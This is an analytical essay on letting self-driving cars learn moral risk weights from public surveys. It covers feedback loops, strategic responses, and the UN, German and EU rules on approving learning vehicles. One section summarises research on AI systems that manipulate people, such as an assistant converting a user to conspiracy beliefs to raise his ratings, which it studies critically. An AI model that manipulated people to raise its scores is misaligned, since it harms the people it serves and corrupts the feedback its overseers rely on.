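"Great danger" seems too strong for a method that researchers have tested only on computers, but there is a specific reason to worry. If a car kills a cyclist, its manufacturer could say that the public had chosen the weights, although no resident ever approved the final numbers. Voters can remove a minister who sets a bad rule, but when the rule is an average of public views, they have no one to remove. Rahwan's suggestion that automated analysis of social media could help measure public values is even more open to this objection, because people who complain about a car online do not know that they are helping to program one.

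Leaving the matter to experts does not involve public debate either, but a survey can let citizens tell those experts what they prefer. Paulo and colleagues quote the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to express their preferences to Germany's ethics commission, especially where its specialists disagreed.

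Researchers could also survey people after a debate. If 200 residents spent a weekend questioning engineers, cyclists and families of crash victims, their answers would be better informed than a website visitor's. Feffer and colleagues likewise recommend discussion alongside voting. But a city could hardly organise such a weekend every month, so its cars would follow occasional public decisions instead of a continuous stream of data.

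### Telling progress from decline

Community values can get worse as well as better. An algorithm that tracks them would follow a change in either direction, because it measures how far opinion has moved, not whether it has improved.

Suppose support for giving cyclists more room falls from 60% to 45%. Residents may have learned that the wider passing distance causes head-on collisions, or a popular broadcaster may have spent the year mocking cyclists. The survey results would be the same in both cases, so the risk weights would change by the same amount.

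Telling the two apart requires looking at why opinion changed. Van Der Weij and colleagues argue that moral values can reasonably change when people get new information, face a new moral problem or have a new experience. When people tried out Google Glass, which had a built-in camera, others felt their privacy was invaded even when it was not recording. Their discomfort suggested that privacy involves shared spaces as well as data. By contrast, the researchers suggest that social media can make people care more about security by creating a negative emotional climate. If frightening videos made passengers demand more protection at pedestrians' expense, their values would have changed without anyone learning that the old balance was wrong.

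Fixing the weights permanently is also risky, because it would block good changes as well as bad ones. If engineers had permanently fixed the priorities of early car design, cars would still do little to protect pedestrians. Asking people why they changed their minds would help distinguish good changes from bad ones, but people do not always know why, and someone would still have to judge whether their reasons were good.

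### Legitimate and illegitimate uses

Paulo and colleagues reject both Harris's dismissal of public preferences and the idea that surveys should decide the matter. Their chapter supports at least three uses of preferences:

- Lawmakers can take them into account, as they do with other public preferences, within the limits of constitutional rights.
- Philosophers can test theories against them. Paulo and colleagues cite David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice should partly match people's everyday beliefs about justice.
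- A majority's judgment can help determine public morality when it is not directed against an identifiable minority.

It also identifies misuses. Researchers should not treat an answer as a person's real preference if the survey left out the option they wanted. A majority also should not decide in its own favour who will die, as when a population that is 70% elderly votes on whether cars should save the elderly or the young. If a majority wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, Paulo and colleagues say that "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow."

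Risk weights nearly always concern identifiable groups, such as passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. If majorities may not decide against identifiable minorities, drivers may have no more right to outvote cyclists than the elderly have to outvote the young. The problem is smaller for pedestrians because nearly everyone walks near traffic at some point, so people voting on how to balance risk between passengers and pedestrians are partly deciding how to spread their own risk.

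### Filtering out unjust preferences

One compromise is to remove unjust preferences first and let the rest set the weights. This is easy when weighing a feature at all is unjust, as with race or social status, because engineers can delete that weight.

Unjust preferences are much harder to handle when they concern a legitimate feature. Suppose that 100 residents say how much a cyclist's risk should count compared with a passenger's. Sixty say 1, 25 say 0.6 because they believe that cyclists knowingly accept some danger, and 15 say 0.2 because they resent cyclists.

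| Preferences included | Average weight for cyclists |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.78 |
| Without the 15 who resent cyclists | 0.88 |
| Without all 40 who want less than 1 | 1 |

The weight rises by 0.10 or 0.22, depending on the filter. One resident who switched from 0.6 to 1 would raise the unfiltered average by only 0.004, so whoever designs the filter has far more influence than any resident. People who resent cyclists could also learn to give the more respectable reason.

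A manufacturer would be a poor choice to apply the filter, because it sells cars to passengers and could classify inconvenient preferences as unjust. Courts and legislatures have a better claim, since they already decide what counts as discrimination. But ideas about injustice change too, so a filter that nobody may revise locks in the views of the people who wrote it. Letting the public revise it by majority vote would stop it from protecting minorities against the majority.

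### Choosing among permissible options

A legislature could set a range of acceptable weights and let people's preferences decide within it, instead of judging their motives. Arfini and colleagues propose a similar system in which country-wide regulations come first, manufacturers' policies second and buyers' moral attitudes third. They reject approaches that only describe people's preferences, but they think an ethical theory for cars cannot ignore how people behave.

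Under this arrangement, preferences affect the car's choice only if the legal range includes the weight at which that choice changes. In the worked example of the passenger and the pedestrian, the car swerves whenever the passenger's weight is below about 0.643. If the law allows weights from 0.4 to 0.5, the car swerves at every permitted setting, and learning from the public makes no difference. The car between the truck and the cyclist changed its choice at an equality weight of 0.1, so if the law allows weights from 0.05 to 0.5, preferences still decide which side it moves towards.

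Preferences would therefore influence everyday driving more than emergencies, provided that the law left little choice about who may die and more choice about small differences in risk. That seems sensible. But in Arfini and colleagues' scheme, buyers make the final choices at the third level, while a cyclist can influence only the country-wide rules. Public preferences could fairly decide what the law leaves open only if the third level included everyone on the road.

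### Preferences as evidence

A third compromise gives preferences no direct control. In reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls made famous, people revise their principles, their judgments about cases, or both until the two fit together.

In Bigman and Gray's forced-choice survey, 99.6% of people preferred saving more lives to saving fewer. This suggests the principle that a car should minimise expected deaths. Arfini and colleagues test that principle with a case in which a beam falls in front of a car. The car can hit a motorcyclist without a helmet, hit one with a helmet, or hit the beam and kill its own passenger. The helmet gives its wearer some chance of surviving, so a car following the principle would hit that rider. If every car did this, wearing a helmet would make riders more likely to be hit in such cases.

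Most people would probably think this unfair. They could keep the principle and accept the result, or change the principle so that cars ignore safety equipment. They would then test the new version on other cases, such as one where two human drivers deliberately block a bridge, knowing that a self-driving car will swerve off it to save them. The survey provides a starting point but does not determine what people should give up when their judgments conflict.

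Philosophers revise their judgments in this way too. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert the trolley, but she had changed her mind by 2008, as Hölzer (2025, *Enter Technico*) notes in a review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars. A preference model would have recorded one changed answer, just as it would have if she had wavered. Her reasons made the change worth considering, even for people who had never doubted the original judgment.

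Paulo and Kirchmair hold that morality is found neither in the "ivory tower" nor simply in what most people believe. Paulo and colleagues point to work by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane on "collective reflective equilibrium in practice" as a way to combine theory with public opinion. Hölzer wants an engineer in the discussion as well, to ask whether software could follow the proposed principles. He concludes that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios instead of swerving. Under that rule, many of the Moral Machine's questions about whom to hit would no longer arise.

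Tracking would have a smaller role under this method. A change in public opinion would be a reason to reconsider a weight but would not change it automatically. For instance, a city could require a panel of residents, engineers, lawyers and philosophers to review the weights whenever support for a rule moved by more than five percentage points. The weights would stay the same between reviews. ValueMonitor, a tool that Van Der Weij and colleagues describe, could also alert the panel. It traces values in written sources even when the texts do not name them.

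If the panel could refuse to follow a change in public opinion, it would be setting the weights, and surveys would be only part of its evidence. Residents would then need to know how the city chose the panel's members, why the members accepted or rejected a change, and how to replace them.

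## What if the car changes the values it measures?

A panel that reviews a city's weights after public opinion has changed needs to know why it changed, because the cars themselves may have caused it. If residents spend years around cars that pass cyclists closely, they may come to think of close passes as normal. The next survey would then find more support for close passes, and engineers would take this as a reason to keep them. This is a feedback loop, in which the car's behaviour changes the data it later learns from.

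A feedback loop can start when people get used to the cars, when they walk or drive differently around them, or when people who dislike the cars stop riding and so stop giving feedback. Recent field studies cover how people move near self-driving cars but do not test whether the cars have changed anyone's view of what is right.

### Getting used to the cars

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people and robots in transit spaces, reviews earlier research in which people did "accommodation work" for robots, such as clearing a space or adapting to the robot's movement. Accommodation can become a habit, and a pedestrian who always waits for robotaxis may eventually stop noticing the delay and so not mention it in a survey.

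Complaints can fade in the same way. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had cleared the crossing. If people complained about this for a year and then stopped, the company could not tell from its records whether they had learned that it was harmless or had given up.

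Software can learn from its own driving. If the historical data that Tesla's Full Self-Driving uses to help set its speed include trips that the software drove, its past speeds help determine its future speeds. Self-driving cars may also affect how fast people drive. Lorinc, writing in *Western City*, mentions anecdotal evidence that robotaxis calm traffic. If they do, a robotaxi that matched the traffic around it would be matching speeds it had helped to set. Waymo has only about a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing market, so this effect is probably still small.

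### Chicken at the crossing

Pedestrians may also take advantage of cautious cars. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but neither wants a collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that going first is worth 1 to a pedestrian and being hit is worth −1,000. If 1% of human drivers would fail to stop, the expected value of stepping out is 1 − 10 = −9, so she waits. If only 0.01% of self-driving cars would fail to stop, it rises to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so she goes.

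Using a model described in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could step in front of self-driving cars with impunity, which would slow the cars in busy cities. This assumes that the cars reliably give way and that pedestrians know they will. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out.

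If he is right, the cars' caution would encourage people to step into the road, and the cars' logs would record many such cases. A planner like Geisslinger and colleagues', which discounts the risk to people who create danger, could then give less weight to pedestrians' safety because of behaviour the cars had encouraged.

The field evidence is mixed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which the car behind had a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human driver. The difference was about as large among cases at similar speeds.

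Drivers could be exploiting the Waymo, but the typical driver who cut in was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, so the gap was already widening. Gaps under five metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common in front of the Waymo (9.1% of cases, against 14.4%). Alhuraish and colleagues add that the extra room Waymos leave ahead may itself make short gaps possible. Their recordings come from a public Waymo dataset, and *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) found that self-driving cars in independent recordings from Phoenix behaved in ways outside the range of that dataset.

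Pedestrians seem to have done the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one model of pedestrian behaviour on 411 dangerous encounters with a self-driving car and another on 2,404 with human-driven vehicles. The modelled pedestrians reacted faster to the self-driving car, crossed more slowly in front of it and gave way to it more often. The figures for giving way come from encounters the models generated, so they are weaker evidence than direct counts.

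Both findings could be true. A pedestrian who is unsure what a car covered in sensors will do has good reason to wait, while a driver protected by a steel body risks less by testing how it reacts. Pedestrians might grow bolder as they learn what the cars do, but researchers would have to follow the same streets for years to find out.

The cars' caution affects crash records too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six times while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. If engineers made the cars yield less to prevent crashes like those six, they could put pedestrians in more danger.

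### The people who leave the sample

Suppose 1,000 people ride in a company's cars. Half want a passenger weight of 0.5 and half want 0.7, so the average is 0.60. The company raises the weight, and 250 of the riders who wanted 0.5 stop riding because they dislike how the cars treat pedestrians. The average among the remaining 750 riders is 0.633. The company's data now seem to support its decision, although nobody has changed their mind.

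People can also opt out of individual trips. A participant in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) would not take a robotaxi when there were many pedestrians on the road. If other riders do the same, passengers' ratings will cover quiet streets better than crowded ones, where the balance between passengers and pedestrians matters most.

Inviting everyone to comment does not solve the problem. Axios asked readers to send in their stories for *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026). Such a request reaches people who never ride, but people with a story to tell are more likely to respond than people with no strong view.

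### Predictions that come true because of the car

*Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in one week, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. But if cars drive past people who look hesitant, people learn to wait, and the next batch of data supports the prediction that hesitant people don't cross.

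*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. Its example of a biased coin can be adapted to a pedestrian crossing. Suppose that 60% of pedestrians at the kerb cross when the software predicts that 50% will, and that each additional percentage point in the prediction raises the share who cross by 0.2 points because the car slows down earlier. If the software predicts 60%, then 62% cross. After engineers retrain it on that result, it predicts 62%, and 62.4% cross. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the outcome settle at 62.5%, a state called performative stability.

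A stable prediction does not necessarily have the lowest average squared error. If the software predicted that 66.7% of pedestrians would cross, 63.3% would do so. The prediction would be more than three points too high, yet its average squared error would fall from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because the pedestrians' behaviour would be slightly less random. So a system that minimises its error can do so partly by making people more predictable.

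Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The formula for the model's error must curve upwards from its lowest point at least as sharply as γ, and its slope must change no faster than β. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the data must shift by less than the model does.

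If the public responds more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose people ask for a passenger weight of 1 whenever the current weight is below 0.5, and a weight of 0 whenever it is 0.5 or more. If each release adopted the latest survey result in full, the weight would alternate between 0 and 1.

The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when engineers release it. That leaves out habituation, since people who have lived with the cars for five years may respond differently from people who have just encountered them. The model can also settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point arrive at the model with the largest error once people have responded. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape its own data and still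 make predictions that practical tests cannot tell apart from real outcomes, so good predictions would not be reassuring either.

### A small bias that grows

A model with two equations shows how these effects can combine. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how strongly cars influence norms.

Suppose that passengers want a passenger weight of 0.66 and pedestrians want 0.54, and that each group makes up half of the public. The true average is 0.60. If passengers send in three quarters of the answers, the survey gives 0.63, which is 0.03 too high. In each round, the car moves halfway towards the survey result, and the public norm moves a tenth of the way towards the car:

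new car weight = car weight + 0.5 × (norm + 0.03 − car weight)

new norm = norm + 0.1 × (car weight − norm)

Both equations use the values from the start of the round, and both weights start at 0.60.

| Updates | Car, if the norm stays fixed | Car, if the norm follows it | Norm, if it follows the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.627 | 0.604 |
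| 6 | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.611 |
| 9 | 0.630 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.646 |

If the norm stays fixed, the car settles at 0.63, so the survey's bias does some damage, but only a limited amount. If the norm follows the car, both soon rise by about 0.0025 a round and never settle. At the ninth update, the car passes the threshold of about 0.643 and, in the worked example, would drive straight at the pedestrian instead of swerving.

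Engineers might see nothing wrong, because the car stays within about 0.005 of the survey result once the drift is steady. Slowing the learning by cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the drift only a little, to 0.0015 a round, so a cap on the size of updates would delay the problem without removing it.

The drift is endless only if nothing else influences the norm. In that case, the public would eventually agree completely with any weight the cars kept for long enough, so the norm shifts by as much as the car's weight does and Perdomo and colleagues' condition fails. Suppose instead that education, news and people's own sense of fairness also pull the norm a tenth of the way back towards 0.60 each round. The norm then settles at 0.63 and the car's weight at 0.66, which is still past the threshold. With a pull of three tenths, the car's weight settles at 0.64, just short of the threshold.

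### When changing people's minds pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that can score better by influencing people, which nothing in the drift model aims to do. In one example, an assistant can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first one −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one +100. The assistant is 100 points down after one round, even after two and 100 ahead after three. If it maximises Bob's total ratings over three or more rounds, its best policy is to convert him.

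A taxi company could create a similar incentive. Suppose that a new passenger gives four stars to a car that shares risk evenly and three to one that favours her over cyclists. After ten rides in the second car, she gets used to it and starts giving it five. Over 30 rides, the first car would earn 120 stars and the second 130. Software that maximised her total would therefore favour her over cyclists, changing her taste in the process.

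Judging the car by her original preferences would remove that particular incentive. But the car could then keep serving those preferences after she had good reason to abandon them. Regular retraining may not help if the car has already influenced her, because she may sincerely ask it to keep behaving the same way.

Optimising each ride separately would also favour the even-handed car here, but it can miss long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a reader today but makes her trust the website less later. They compare eight possible objectives, including these. All eight either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only policy they accept.

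These results come from small mathematical models of one person, not experiments with cars. They assume that the person's ratings are well defined in each state of mind and that doing nothing is a meaningful baseline. They show what the best policy for a given objective would be, but don't show that existing software has found it. Still, they are a good reason not to tune a planner's moral weights to maximise long-run satisfaction.

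### Organised voters, owners and companies

People who know that their answers affect the cars may answer strategically. In a survey of 280 people whose honest answers for the passenger weight average 0.60, 31 of them can raise the average above 0.643 by all answering 1.

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic behaviour as a special case of their theory. In their simulation, loan applicants alter details such as their number of open credit lines, and they alter them twice as much when doing so is half as hard. The guarantee that retraining settles therefore holds only if distortion is fairly hard, but giving a false survey answer takes almost no effort. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) adds that performative prediction assumes people respond smoothly and does not model their aims. An organised campaign may not respond smoothly. Its members might ignore the survey until the average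 neared a threshold, then all answer at once.

Owners could do something similar with takeovers, for example by agreeing on a forum to take the wheel whenever their cars slowed for a cyclist. Pedestrians can distort the data without meaning to. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a late-night crowd in San Francisco that climbed on Waymos, and quotes someone who worried that this teaches AI "that people are harmful". The report doesn't indicate that Waymo learns moral weights from such scenes, but a system that did would have to avoid treating one rowdy crowd as typical of pedestrians.

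A company has more influence than any of these groups because it chooses the starting weight. In the drift model with an unbiased survey, if the norm starts at 0.60 and the company starts its cars at 0.70, the two meet at about 0.617. The company has then permanently moved public opinion without falsifying any survey answers. If the cars' step size is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the norm and the cars' weight meet at 0.65, because the public does half of the adjusting. A company that wanted to favour its passengers could therefore choose a high starting weight and a small step size, and describe the slow learning as caution.

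Some attempts to change survey results are legitimate. If a cyclists' group persuades residents that close passes are dangerous, the norm has changed, and the cars should perhaps follow. A survey average can't distinguish this from a case where the group tells its members to exaggerate, which changes the data but not the norm.

### Asking everyone at risk

The most direct remedy for the 0.03 bias is to survey a random sample of everyone the cars put at risk, whether or not they ride. If the company knows that passengers are half of the public but give three quarters of the answers, it can also weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its size, which brings the average back to 0.60. Random invitations also make organised campaigns harder, because a group with 1% of the residents would expect about three of the 280 places, far fewer than the 31 it needs.

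But reweighting works only if the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. Pedestrians who have given up complaining may think differently from those who still fill in surveys. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes retraining methods that protect underrepresented groups, but these methods cannot recover opinions that nobody recorded.

A small remaining bias matters less, though it still accumulates. If better sampling cut the error from 0.03 to 0.005, the car in the drift model would cross the threshold at the 95th update instead of the ninth. With monthly updates, that would take almost eight years, which leaves much more time to notice the drift.

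### Leaving some cities out

A company could test whether its cars are changing the norm by keeping the old weights in some cities and comparing how opinion changes there and in cities with updated cars. Better sampling alone would not show this. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a departure from how people's preferences would have developed without the system. If support for a rule rose by seven points in cities with updated cars and four points in the others, the updates would have caused about three points of the rise, assuming opinion would otherwise have changed equally in both groups.

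That proviso is hard to guarantee. Residents of both groups of cities travel, read the same news and see the same advertisements. Cars with the old weights also influence people, so the comparison measures only the effect of the update. Measuring the effect of the cars themselves would require a comparison with cities that have none.

The surveys would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, a company would need about 8,700 respondents in each group of cities, both before and after the change, or nearly 35,000 in all. This estimate doesn't account for local events, such as a fatal crash in one city, whose effects a larger sample would not average out. If the new weights made the cars safer, people in the comparison cities would not benefit until the study ended.

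### Asking for reasons

A car's log might show that a pedestrian waited at the kerb, but not whether she was happy to wait or had learned that the cars don't stop. Researchers could find out through short interviews. If most people said they waited because they had no choice, engineers should not count their waiting as consent.

Hearing people's reasons would also help a panel tell habituation from a considered change of mind, but some answers are consistent with both. A cyclist who says she has got used to close passes may have stopped noticing a danger, or may have learned from hundreds of safe passes that she had overestimated it.

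Interviews also work less well the longer the cars have been around. Once converted, Bob would give sincere reasons for wanting more conspiracy theories. After ten years in cars that pass cyclists closely, a driver may sincerely say that cyclists don't mind, and the cyclists who did mind may have stopped cycling.

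## Can the law approve a car whose priorities keep changing?

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in Europe, a public authority examines an example of it and approves the type. Every car sold as that model must then match the approved type. This suits brakes and headlamps, which leave the factory in their final form. But a car that learns new risk weights becomes different from the version the authority examined. If its passenger weight rises from 0.60 at approval to 0.65 a year later, a car that was approved to swerve in the worked example will now go straight.

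Lawmakers could ban changes to a car's priorities, have regulators check each change before it reaches the road, or have them check how the company makes changes. A ban would also block corrections. Regulators could check each change if it came in a software release, but they would have to work fast, since Waymo began replacing one version of its software after 11 weeks. They could not keep up with online learning, because a fleet of 3,000 cars could produce 3,000 new sets of weights in an afternoon.

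UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. A manufacturer must work out whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, ask the authority to extend the approval. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) judges that this only partly solves the problem. An update can change braking or steering months after approval, and the existing functional-safety standard sets out no process for recertifying the car.

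It is also hard to tell which updates to moral weights matter, because even a tiny one can cross the threshold at which the car's choice changes.

### What the UN approved in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN body that sets vehicle standards approved its first rules for cars that do all of the driving. The rules are set out in two documents with matching technical requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the drafts, which cover cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as on motorways, as well as more capable ones. The drafts exclude driver assistance, so they would not apply to Tesla's supervised FSD.

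According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or anyone else. The manufacturer shows this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car always leaves cyclists enough room, argue that the planner gives their risk enough weight to ensure this, and support the argument with simulations, track tests and road trials. If the weights later change, the claim may still be true, but the evidence comes from tests of the car with its old weights.

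The standard leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom over how to divide risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft set no numerical performance requirements. The draft did require a car to aim to reduce the severity of any collision it could not avoid. This arguably rules out a passenger weight of 0.7 in the worked example, because that weight would make the car choose the greater expected harm. But the requirement does not settle where a car should drive between the truck and the cyclist, because the car is not about to hit either. Competent and careful human drivers also choose different positions in that situation.

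Manufacturers must also monitor their cars on the road, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to improve their hazard analysis. This should reveal a new weight that causes crashes. A small shift towards cyclists could go unreported for much longer, because companies have to report only certain kinds of event. Draft guidance listed by the register GlobalAutoRegs includes thresholds for critical occurrences.

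Better warning signs might help. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving slightly better than time to collision did (0.883 against 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But neither measure captures how much room a car leaves beside a cyclist.

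### Updates and learning after approval

The law firms' summaries mention software updates and continuous monitoring, but no specific rule for a car that keeps learning while in use. The working group that drafted the UN rules considers part of this unfinished. In May 2026, it listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for further work, and the UN has extended the group's mandate by three years.

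In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators check how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing, change control and monitoring, so they would not have to approve each updated model again. This would suit a car that learns, because the company could change its risk weights under a procedure the regulator had already audited. But an audit of the procedure might not reveal that the latest update had moved risk from passengers to cyclists.

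Japan is concerned about cars in which a single AI model does everything from detecting objects to choosing a path, because it is hard to see how the model makes decisions, reproduce them, or find the cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the problems, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. If regulators cannot identify a model's priorities when they approve it, they will struggle even more to tell whether an update has changed them.

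The experts are also still discussing whom the car should protect. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the question in July. If the proposal were adopted, a planner with no term for harm to animals would need to add one.

### Where the UN rules apply

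UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the members that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object, so the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier expected date, about a month after the June vote.

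Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement from 1998, which includes the United States, China and Canada. Twelve parties voted for it, including those three, the European Union and Britain, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation is a template with no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should begin the process of adopting all or part of it, or give written notice if it finds it cannot. China had already begun to write a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

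Mutual recognition of approvals is awkward for a car that follows local values. Suppose the Dutch authority approves a car whose weights come from a survey of Dutch residents. Japan would normally have to accept that approval, even if people in Japan would divide the risk differently. The manufacturer has to declare where the car can operate, so it could limit the car to Dutch roads. It would then lose much of the benefit of a single approval.

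### Germany's limits on learned weights

Germany has rules about the weights themselves. An ethics commission set up by its transport minister published 20 recommendations in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). In accidents that the car cannot avoid, Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, or setting one victim off against another. Under the rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

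Rule 18 allows vehicles to learn in use only if the learning makes them safer, meets the safety requirements for vehicle control, and does not undermine the commission's other rules. A car that learns to recognise cyclists in fog could pass this test. A car that learns from a survey to favour its passengers probably could not, because this only moves risk from one group to another. Even learning to divide risk more equally might fail, because it can raise the total risk, as in the example of the truck and the cyclist.

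The commission also recommended handing over relevant driving scenarios to a central catalogue at a neutral body, which could use them to develop common standards and acceptance tests. Suppose the catalogue contains five versions of the worked example, in which the pedestrian's probability of death is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The car starts going straight at passenger weights of about 0.545, 0.583, 0.615, 0.643 and 0.667 respectively. Updating the weight from 0.60 to 0.65 changes the car's choice in two of the five scenarios, so a test would detect it. Updating it from 0.62 to 0.64 changes none of them, but might change the outcome of a real accident in which the probability is between 0.8 and 0.9.

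A 2021 act turned part of rule 9 into law. It requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

| Learned weight | 2017 recommendations | 2021 act |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or fitness | Forbidden in unavoidable accidents | Forbidden where lives are unavoidably at stake |
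| Number of people injured | Possibly allowed as a general aim | Not specifically mentioned |
| Passenger's life against a bystander's | May not sacrifice an uninvolved bystander | Not specifically mentioned |
| Equality of risk in everyday lane position | Not specifically mentioned | Outside the clause on endangered lives |

A German car's emergency software therefore could not use a weight based on the preference for sparing the young that appeared in the Moral Machine. It also could not use the weight of −1.30 that Gros and colleagues found for harming a victim who had lived very little of their life. This is true no matter how many people share the preference or how steadily they hold it.

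Engineers could remove the age weight incorrectly, though. Suppose people in a survey care about age and not location, but 80% of pedestrians near schools are children, against 20% elsewhere. If engineers leave age out when they fit the model, the weight on location will include part of people's concern for children. If the true weight on being a child is 1, "near a school" would get a weight of roughly 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and an adult walking past a school would benefit from it. It would be better to include age when fitting the model and set its weight to zero afterwards.

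The German clause prohibits weighting lives by personal characteristics, but it is not obvious whether using those characteristics to forecast injuries more accurately counts as weighting. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a planner that estimated harm accurately would treat them differently even if it gave age no weight. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided this by leaving age and sex out of their harm model.

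The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles, has a similar rule. It forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also forbids putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside. On a natural reading, this rules out any passenger weight above 0.5 in an emergency, so neither an egoist knob setting nor a survey result of 0.6 would be legal.

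### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops.

The drift model in the previous section seems to fit this description, but "biased" is hard to apply there. A survey that oversamples passengers is clearly biased. But if residents have sincerely come to agree with the car's priorities, a regulator can call the new weight biased only by deciding that their earlier views should still count.

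Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. According to the act's preamble, these are systems that adapt automatically, so the ordinary test for modifications would apply to a release update that engineers prepare by hand.

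This offers a way to approve a car whose priorities change, but the provider would have to describe the effects of the changes as well as their size. In the truck and cyclist example, the car moves towards the truck once the equality weight exceeds 0.1. If the provider declares a range from 0.2 to 0.3, the car stays near the truck throughout. If it declares an equally wide range from 0.05 to 0.15, the car may change sides.

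However, these articles do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because Article 2 exempts them from most of the act and leaves the details to vehicle law. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Those include Article 15 on feedback loops but not Article 43 on planned changes, which is in a different part of the act. A carmaker therefore cannot rely on Article 43 to avoid a new approval.

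The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay has little direct effect on cars, whose manufacturers must follow vehicle law in the meantime.

### Recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specifically covers automated driving. A company can therefore install new weights without federal approval, though a state may set its own conditions. If the company or NHTSA finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the company must recall the vehicles and fix them for free.

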